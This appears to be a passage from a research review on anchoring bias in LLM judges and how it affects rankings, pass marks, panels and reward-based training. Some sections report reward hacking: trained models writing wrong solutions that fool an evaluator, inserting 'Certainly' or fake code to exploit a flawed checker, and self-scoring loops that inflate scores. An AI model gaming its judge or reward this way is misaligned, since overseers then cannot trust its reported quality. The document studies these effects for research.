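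Judges sometimes reject an answer given in the prompt. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that judges often disregarded the reference when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. The physics judges described earlier, however, made much larger errors when given a false solution. This may be because a model can recall a well-known fact immediately but has to work through a physics problem.

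To test whether a stated answer influences a judge's calculation or the judge is just lenient when checking it, an experimenter could have the judge solve the same problem with no answer in the prompt, with one wrong answer, and with a different wrong answer. If each wrong answer makes the judge more likely to produce that particular answer, the stated answer is influencing the calculation. If the judge's own solutions stay the same but it accepts both wrong answers when asked for a verdict, it is checking them too leniently.

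A developer can delete an earlier grader's score from the prompt, but deleting the final answer would leave the judge with nothing to check, so the only remedy is for the judge to form its own view before using the answer. This is simple when the answer is a number but much harder when it is an essay, which has no single correct version. Zhou suggests that judges of open-ended work could first commit to a rubric or to tests that a program can run, but leaves this to future research.

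## Effects on rankings, pass marks and comparisons between systems

People mostly use judges to find out which system is better or which work passes. Anchoring can shift every score without changing those results if all the work has the same anchor, but it can reverse them if the anchors differ.

### A linear model of anchored scores

Let b be the baseline score, A the anchor and w the anchor slope. The simplest model moves each score a fixed fraction of the way to the anchor:

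anchored score = (1 − w)b + wA

This is the equation used earlier for GPT-4.1, without its constant term. The examples below set w at 0.2, a little under GPT-4.1's slope of 0.267 on the relativity summary.

The equation implies that a low anchor lowers high scores more than middling ones, with the drop growing by w for each additional point of baseline score. Across their 160 combinations of judge and text, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that the drop grew by 0.21 per point of baseline (95% interval 0.01 to 0.41). This is consistent with a slope of about 0.2, but after adjustment for judge and task type, the interval includes zero.

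For two systems, the difference in anchored scores is

(1 − w)(b₁ − b₂) + w(A₁ − A₂)

If two systems have the same anchor, their order stays the same, and the gap between their scores shrinks by a fifth when the anchor's weight, w, is 0.2. If the anchors differ, the order reverses once the weaker system's anchor exceeds the stronger system's by more than (1 − w)/w times the gap in baseline scores, or four times the gap when w is 0.2.

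Suppose a score is 0.8 times the baseline plus 0.2 times the anchor, and the baselines are 4.1 for System 1 and 3.9 for System 2. System 2 scores higher if its anchor exceeds System 1's by more than 0.8. With anchors of 3.0 for System 1 and 4.5 for System 2, System 1 scores 0.8 × 4.1 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 3.88 and System 2 scores 0.8 × 3.9 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 4.02.

This could happen if the prompt included each system's score from the previous evaluation. A system that had improved from 3.0 to 4.1 would get 3.88, so a fifth of its improvement would be missing from the score. Anchors drawn at random for each answer distort a comparison less. If both systems' anchors come from the same distribution, the anchor term has about the same average for both systems over many answers, although the ranking of individual answers may still change.

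The linear model doesn't fit every case. When GPT-4.1 was warned to ignore the metadata, the value of the prior score no longer affected the score it gave, but the presence of a prior score still lowered that score by 0.46. Two systems with prior scores would then be compared fairly, even if their prior scores differed. But if only System 1 had a prior score, its new score would fall from 4.1 to 3.64, below System 2's 3.9.

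### Pass marks

With a pass mark of T, an answer passes if its baseline score is at least

T + (T − A) × w / (1 − w)

If the pass mark is 4.0, an anchor of 3.0 raises the baseline score needed to pass to 4.25, and an anchor of 4.5 lowers it to 3.875. An anchor of 4.0 changes no pass or fail decisions, even though it moves nearly every score.

Suppose each system gives five answers. System 1's baseline scores are 3.6, 3.9, 4.1, 4.3 and 4.6, and System 2's are 3.4, 3.7, 3.9, 4.1 and 4.4.

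| Anchors | System 1: average | System 2: average | System 1: passes | System 2: passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 3.90 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.0 for both | 3.88 | 3.72 | 2 | 1 |
| 4.5 for both | 4.18 | 4.02 | 4 | 3 |
| 3.0 for System 1, 4.5 for System 2 | 3.88 | 4.02 | 2 | 3 |

In the last row, five of the ten answers pass, the same number as with no anchors. A developer who monitored only the overall pass rate would miss that the better system now has fewer passes.

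A similar reversal can occur when the judge gives only a pass or a fail. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) considers a judge that passes 90% of good outputs and fails 95% of bad ones. If these rates are the same for the old and new versions of a product, the measured difference between the versions is 85% of the true difference and in the same direction.

Now suppose that 63% of the old version's outputs are good and 65% of the new version's are, but the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good outputs. The pass rates are

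old: 0.63 × 0.90 + 0.37 × 0.05 = 58.55%

new: 0.65 × 0.87 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 58.30%

A real improvement of 2 points looks like a loss of 0.25. Schultzberg gives a judge's preference for its own writing as an example of a cause, but a failing score attached only to the new version's outputs could have the same effect.

### Why repeated calls do not help

Averaging several gradings of the same work reduces random error. If the calls are independent,

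expected squared error = bias² + variance / number of calls

The number of calls doesn't affect the bias. In the example, System 1's anchor gives it a bias of 3.88 − 4.10, or −0.22. The table assumes that each system's single scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error.

| Calls per system | Typical error in System 1's score | Chance that System 2 comes first |
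|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 73% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 98% |

The error can't fall below 0.22, and extra calls make the wrong ranking almost certain. Testing the systems on more tasks has the same effect if the anchors stay the same.

Consistent scores are poor evidence of accurate ones, even without an anchor. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), Llama-3-8B, an older small model, graded 300 answers three times each. It gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores averaged 23 points out of 100 above those of nine human raters.

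Asking for several scores in one reply changes the prompt, so it could change the bias as well as the random error. Jhang compared single estimates with the weighted average of five estimates from one reply. When the anchor was described as random, its slope fell from 0.946 to 0.338 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.039 to 0.197 for gpt-oss-120b. The task was factual estimation, not grading, and Jhang reports the changes only descriptively, but they give no reason to expect the method to reliably reduce anchoring in grading.

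### Panels of judges

A panel can cancel errors that differ between its members. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the MT-Bench questions and judge all the answers. They then resampled the data and compared each ranking with the full panel's. A single judge chosen at random put a different model first in 51% of the samples. Rotating the five judges among the answers reduced this to 20% with the same number of calls. A judge that was equally harsh to every system would not change their order, so the benefit came partly from cancelling the judges' preferences for different systems.

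Zhu and colleagues point out that averaging a panel's scores does not remove a bias that all the judges share. If every judge sees the same anchor A and has the same baseline b, the panel's average moves by w̄(A − b), where w̄ is the judges' average slope. When the prompt included a prior score, the average of the eight judges tested by Kapetanovic and colleagues fell by 0.25, ten times the drop in Llama-3.3-70B's score alone.

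Panels also remove less random error than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and calculated the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ. The number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

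k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the size of the panel. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. As k grows, the figure approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though a developer would need correct answers to know which member was best. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulation. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

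Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

Kohli's judges saw no anchor, and anchoring could make such panels worse in two ways. A common shift adds a bias that has nothing to do with ρ, because a correlation ignores averages. The expected squared error of a panel's average score is

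bias² + variance / effective number of judges

With the earlier bias of −0.22 and standard deviation of 0.5, nine independent judges would have a typical error of 0.28. If they were worth only 2.18 judges, it would be 0.40. (Kohli measured right and wrong verdicts, so using the figure for scores is only an illustration.)

Anchors that vary between items also correlate the judges' errors when every judge on a panel sees the same anchor for each item. Suppose these anchors are drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 3.99, as in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues. With w at 0.2, they add a shared error with a variance of 0.2² × 3.99² / 12, or 0.053. If the judges' other errors are independent with a variance of 0.25, the correlation between two judges' errors is 0.053 / 0.303, or 0.175, and averaging nine judges reduces random error only as much as averaging 3.7 independent judges would.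 Giving each judge a different random anchor would remove this correlation, but the panel's average would still move towards the average anchor.

### What correlation with human scores misses

Developers often test a judge by correlating its scores with human ones. With a common anchor and w below 1, the linear model gives

correlation of (1 − w)b + wA with h = correlation of b with h

where h is the human score. Shrinking every gap in the same proportion makes no more difference to a correlation than the constant shift in the first section did, so this test can't detect a common anchor, however many items it includes.

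*Judge's Verdict* (2025) tests judges first by correlation and then by Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, adds two measures that can reveal a shift: the average distance between the judge's grades and the human grades, and kappa for the decision to pass or fail.

*LLM Judges as Raters* applied a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000 to the Brazilian essays. Amazon's Nova Lite had a correlation of 0.47 with the human scores, not far below the best judge's 0.56, yet 56% of the essays passed on the human score and failed on Nova Lite's. Using 100 human-marked essays to correct its average harshness cut this to 10%, but raised the share of essays that Nova Lite wrongly passed from 1% to 16%.

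A developer can correct for a common anchor in a similar way, because the linear model is reversible:

baseline score = (anchored score − wA) / (1 − w)

For System 1, (3.88 − 0.6) / 0.8 gives back 4.1. This is a straight-line conversion like the one described earlier, so the developer can estimate it from human-marked work, provided the judge grades the same work with the anchor in its prompt. Lee and colleagues also consider human-marked work essential for correcting pass rates. If the anchor later changed from 3.0 to 4.5 and the developer kept the old conversion, every converted score would be 0.375 too high.

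No single conversion works if the anchors differ. In the example, it would have to turn 3.88 into 4.1 and the higher score of 4.02 into 3.9. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), developers who replace one judge with another face the same limit, because calibration can correct a general shift but can't restore the order of items that have changed places. With anchors, the developer may still be able to correct the scores if the software recorded the anchor for each item. The formula can then use each item's own value of A, provided that the linear model holds and w is known.

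### Estimating an anchor effect by regression

A regression can estimate the anchor's effect along with the differences between judges and systems. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, developed a suitable framework at the UK AI Security Institute. It treats each score as a reading of a continuous underlying scale:

log[P(score ≤ j) / P(score > j)] = cⱼ − φ

Here φ is the work's position on the underlying scale as the judge sees it, and the cutpoints cⱼ divide that scale into scores. The cutpoints don't have to be evenly spaced, so the step from 4 to 5 can be harder than the step from 3 to 4.

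Dubois and colleagues build φ from terms for the grader, the system and the item. They don't include anchors, but one of their examples gives each grader its own slope for the length of an answer. Adapting that idea to anchors gives

φ = item + system + judge + M × [δ + κ(A − 3)]

where M is 1 if the prompt includes an anchor and 0 if it doesn't. Each judge has its own δ and κ. The first is the effect of an anchor of 3, and the second is the effect of raising the anchor by a point. Including both allows for a judge like the warned GPT-4.1. To test whether anchors affect some systems more than others, an experimenter would also let δ and κ vary by system.

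The framework is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each term. Suppose κ is estimated at 0.4, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.7, and an answer has an even chance of scoring at least 4. Raising the answer's anchor by one point multiplies those odds by e^0.4, which raises the chance to 60%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 67%.

An experimenter can also use the interval to argue that an effect is negligible. Dubois and colleagues suggest treating effects between about −0.18 and 0.18 on this scale as too small to matter. If the whole interval for κ lies inside that range, the evidence favours a negligible slope. If the interval includes zero but extends outside the range, the experiment may only have been too small.

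The framework can also separate bias from noise. In one simulated example, agreement between graders was worse than chance. It rose substantially after Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average harshness, so most of the disagreement was systematic. All the examples are simulated, so they show how the method works but provide no evidence about real judges.

The regression also has to allow for anchors that affect some items more than others. Otherwise, it treats a thousand gradings of one essay as if they were a thousand essays. If the anchor's effect varies between items with variance τ², and the difference between one anchored score and one baseline score for the same item has variance σ², the standard error of the mean shift is

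√(τ² / n + σ² / nm)

for n items with m pairs of calls each. More calls shrink only the second term. In the regression, letting δ and κ vary by item serves the same purpose.

Kapetanovic and colleagues averaged the calls for each text before resampling the texts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this gives a 95% interval about 0.9 points wide. Treating the model's 16,000 anchored and baseline calls as independent would have given an interval only about 0.1 points wide. Scoring four times as many texts would roughly halve the 0.9-point width, but making four times as many calls on the same texts would hardly change it.

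## Effects on models trained with AI feedback

Developers also train models on judges' scores, a practice called AI feedback. An anchoring error in those scores could affect every answer the trained model writes.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) was an early example of training with AI feedback. A model revised its own answers to fit written principles, then chose the better of two answers. Anthropic used those choices to train a second model that supplied rewards. *RLAIF* (2023), by researchers at Google, found that AI preferences worked about as well as human ones for training models to summarise and hold conversations. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model scored its own answers out of five and learned to prefer the highest-scoring ones.

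*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, reports that for tasks a program can't check, DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model, which outputs only a number. Instead, the model in training judges its own answers against rubrics, and the training improves its judging and its answers together.

### Four ways to use a score

The table shows how developers turn scores into training signals and how anchoring affects each method, assuming the linear model from the previous section with an anchor slope below 1.

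| Method | Use of the scores | Same anchor for all answers to a question | Different anchors for those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | The model learns to prefer the higher-scoring of two answers | Same order, unless scores tie | The order may reverse |
| Best-of-n selection | The developer keeps the highest-scoring of n answers | Same winner, unless scores tie | A worse answer may win |
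| Cut-off | The developer keeps every answer that reaches a set score | Too many or too few answers pass | The wrong answers may pass |
| Rewards normalised within a group | The model learns to write more answers like those above the group's average | The error cancels, unless scores tie | The error remains |

A single score can serve several of these purposes. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) uses the same rubric score both to choose between two answers and as a normalised reward.

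The results in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* fit the second row. When the judge's scores were averaged, showing it the same scored example for all four answers made no clear difference to which answer it chose.

Score cut-offs do not reduce the error from anchoring, because they work like the pass marks in the previous section. They can also change the mix of training data. In the tests by Kapetanovic and colleagues, a failing prior score lowered the scores of factual answers much more than those of code reviews, so a filter using such scores would probably remove more of the factual answers.

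Flawed answers that get through a filter may also make poor training data. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on answers that had scored well despite deliberate flaws. The resulting model scored lower than one trained on clean answers.

### Normalised rewards and whole-number scores

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question, often eight. The judge scores each one, and the method calculates

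advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers to a question share an anchor, it adds the same amount to each reward and shrinks the gaps between rewards in the same proportion. Subtracting the mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the shrinkage, so the advantages stay the same. The anchor can differ from one question to another.

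In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of errors in training rewards and describe Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division. The shrinkage remains with that variant, so a slope of 0.2 would make the advantages a fifth smaller.

The cancellation can fail if the judge gives scores in whole numbers. The table uses four answers to one question, an anchor of 4 and a slope of 0.2.

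| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with no anchor | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Score with the anchor | 3.52 | 3.92 | 4.08 | 4.48 |
| Advantage in both cases | −1.39 | −0.23 | 0.23 | 1.39 |
| Rounded score with no anchor | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Advantage | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Rounded score with the anchor | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last case, the model learns nothing from the group, although the judge's unrounded scores still differ for all four answers. A slope of 0.2 is enough to produce the tie because the unrounded scores of answers A and D were close to a rounding boundary. If those scores had been exactly 3 and 5, the tie would have required a slope above 0.5.

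A tied group wastes computing time but doesn't teach the model anything wrong if the judge's score is the only reward. Many developers add other rewards, such as a small bonus for correct formatting. If all four answers score 4 and one earns a bonus of 0.1, its advantage is 1.73 and the others' is −0.58. The small bonus then has a large effect on training, and the model learns about formatting but nothing about quality. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a version of this for a reward that combines a judge's score with a test of whether a solution works. When the judge gives every answer in the group the same score, the reward ranks the answers only by the test.

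Developers can avoid most ties by using the mean of the judge's distribution instead of a whole number. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) did this with two judges combined, but this change alone didn't improve training. The trained model scored 0.330 on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical questions, compared with about 0.34 after training with the better judge alone. The best version, which scored 0.364, also set the advantage to zero for answers on which the two judges strongly disagreed, so that training ignored them. A shared anchor could weaken that safeguard by making the judges agree more often.

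Another way to avoid ties is to rank the answers. *RankBuffer* (2026) describes a method that deliberately puts anchors in the judge's prompt. The anchors are earlier answers to the same question, stored in order from worst to best. The judge places each new answer in that order, then ranks the new answers that landed in the same place. The method converts the final ranking into evenly spaced rewards from −1 to 1. A model trained this way scored 82.80 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, compared with 72.73 for ordinary GRPO. However, the same judge model supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's preferences.

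When the judge saw the labels of the stored answers in order but not their text, the trained model's score fell to 51.93. The text of the anchors therefore seems essential to this method.

### Judges that train different models

Liu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with five different judges, all applying the same rubrics. The trained models scored from 0.296 to 0.339 on HealthBench, up from 0.257 before training. On a set of difficult science questions, averages over five training runs ranged from 0.345 to 0.406. Normalisation cancels differences in harshness between judges, so the differences between the trained models must come mostly from how the judges ordered or spaced the answers, or from chance.

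The judges differed, among other things, in how they rewarded length. On a subset of HealthBench, 97% of answers from the model trained with gpt-oss-120b as the judge reached the 4,000-character limit, compared with 4% before training. Normalising scores within a group does not remove an error linked to a property of the answer, such as its length, because the error raises some scores in the group and not others.

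### Random anchors and learnable anchors

Anchors that vary at random between answers act as noise. Suppose the candidates' baseline scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and each candidate has its own random anchor between 0 and 3.99. With a slope of 0.2, the real differences have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the anchors add noise of 0.23. Best-of-n selection then keeps roughly

0.4 / √(0.4² + 0.23²) = 87%

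of the improvement it would have given without anchors.

Random errors in accept-or-reject verdicts have a similar effect. If acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, subtracting the group mean removes the false-positive rate f, and the remaining signal is multiplied by 1 − f − m, where m is the false-negative rate. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment they describe, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

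A model can learn to write "I would give this 9 out of 10" in its answers if the judge follows such remarks, but it can't learn to produce a random number that software adds afterwards. Ties make this habit easier to learn. If four answers would all score 4 and such a remark raises one of them to 5, that answer gets an advantage of 1.73, regardless of its quality.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested learnable errors directly, though not with anchors. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker with planted errors. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and then recovered.

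Wrongly accepting answers did more damage. In one version, the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and in another any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. Accuracy fell less with "Certainly" because the model added the word and mostly reasoned as before, whereas with "python" it wrote imitation computer code and made up the output.

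The model did not learn a trigger that worked only half the time. The danger from an anchor would depend on how much it raises the reward and how often the model already produces it. Training can't reinforce a phrase that never appears in the model's answers, because the phrase is never rewarded.

Models also learn to exploit real judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that a model learned to write wrong solutions that led its evaluator to answer "Yes" when asked about their quality. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell sharply. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. In Zhou's self-play experiments, described earlier, the judge's pass rate also rose without any gain in accuracy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a similar problem outside mathematics.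 In counselling and creative writing, reward-model scores rose steadily during training while quality on separate benchmarks began to fall.

### Essays rewritten and judged by the same model

Scores and quality can also diverge without any training. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each rewrite 23 college application essays five times. Each model was both author and judge, and before each rewrite the judge wrote feedback and gave scores from 1 to 10. The author and the judge could each see either one or three previous rounds, which made four settings and 92 series of essays per model. Three people scored every essay using the same rubric, without seeing the other drafts.

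With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose far above the human scores, which fell in the last round. In one published series, the judge's average score across criteria rose from 5.8 to 8.6 after two light revisions. A second GPT-3.5 judge that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from judging inside the revision loop. GPT-4's scores were less inflated, and human scores for its later drafts improved.

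When the GPT-3.5 author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human ones, and more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant, but each setting had only 23 series, so a real gap could have gone undetected. Pan and colleagues suggest that shared context leads the author and judge to misread the rubric in the same way.

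Simple anchoring can't explain the inflation, because the earlier drafts had lower scores and a pull towards those scores would have slowed the rise. The judge may have assumed that a draft was better because it followed the judge's advice. The inflation also contrasts with a result from Kapetanovic and colleagues, who found that describing one creative-writing text as a revision slightly lowered GPT-4.1's score.

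Later work connects such loops to training. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) compares three ways of exploiting an evaluator's mistakes: changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompts. Wahi argues that which method is most vulnerable depends on where the evaluator's mistakes are, as well as on how far the system moves from its original behaviour.

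### Weaker judgments with little effect on the trained model

An error in a judge's scores may do little harm to the model trained on them. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this for several ways of prompting a judge. Its main measure is how well a model trained on the judgments answers new questions, as scored by a stronger grader that takes no part in the training.

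Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B on medical and scientific questions using GRPO. A judge decided whether each answer met each criterion in a rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The judge assessed the criteria either in separate calls or all in one call, where earlier verdicts could influence later ones.

Using one call made the judgments less accurate in seven of eight settings, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, also became more lenient, particularly on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list.

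The next table shows the results for science. A group has no signal when all eight answers get the same reward. In each cell, the first figure is for separate calls and the second is for a single call. Test scores run from 0 to 1.

| Trained model | Judge | Groups with no signal | Score on ResearchQA | Score on RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 4.7%, 25.3% | 0.371, 0.332 | 0.302, 0.306 |
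| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 6.4%, 6.6% | 0.383, 0.362 | 0.334, 0.335 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 2.6%, 33.8% | 0.558, 0.547 | 0.516, 0.494 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | 4.3%, 7.6% | 0.557, 0.562 | 0.522, 0.521 |

Across all 16 comparisons, including the medical ones, using one call lowered the test score by an average of only 0.008, and one call scored higher in six of them. In the third row, the model learned nothing from about a third of the groups, yet its test scores fell by only 0.011 and 0.022. This is good evidence that not every flaw in a judge seriously damages the model it trains. Ties mostly slow learning, and leniency towards all the answers in a group cancels out.

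This is only limited reassurance, because the judges gave true-or-false verdicts and the experiment did not separate anchoring from the other effects of using one call. The trained models were also small, although a 7-billion-parameter version showed no consistent advantage for either method. One result fell by about a tenth, from 0.371 to 0.332, which the average does not show.

Ties may still affect how well the trained model performs. Replacing true-or-false verdicts with scores from 0 to 10 reduced ties in all eight settings and produced a better model after training in 10 of 16 comparisons, even though the scores weren't consistently more accurate.

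Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a judge's written critique can anchor the verdict that follows. Models trained with a judge that gave its verdict before its critique had the best or joint-best score in 12 of 16 comparisons. But anchoring can't fully explain this result. Models trained with a judge that wrote no critique usually did worse than those trained with the verdict-first judge, although neither judge had a critique to influence its verdict.

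Revising answers once with a judge's feedback improved them in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points out of 100. Unlike in the experiment by Pan and colleagues, the author and judge were different models, and the author never saw the judge's scores.

### A direct test of anchored rewards

No published experiment seems to have compared a model trained on deliberately anchored scores with one trained on unanchored scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues mention preference learning as a use for judges but measured only the scores. The link between anchoring and the behaviour of trained models is therefore inferred from the arithmetic of the training methods and from experiments with other reward errors.

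Researchers could test for these effects directly with existing experimental designs. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes pairs of GRPO runs that share a starting model, prompts and schedule, and differ only in the part of the reward model that produces the score. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not used in the training, then rated the trained models' answers to 100 new prompts. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a similar test for selection, in which models learn from answers that a biased reward model chose.

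An experimenter could adapt these designs by training four copies of a model on the same questions. The judge would see no prior score for the first copy's answers, the same prior score for every answer from the second, and a random prior score for each answer from the third. For the fourth, the prior score would be high whenever the answer contained a certain phrase. If the judge follows prior scores, the arithmetic implies that the second copy would suffer little except from ties, the third would learn more slowly, and the fourth would use the phrase often.
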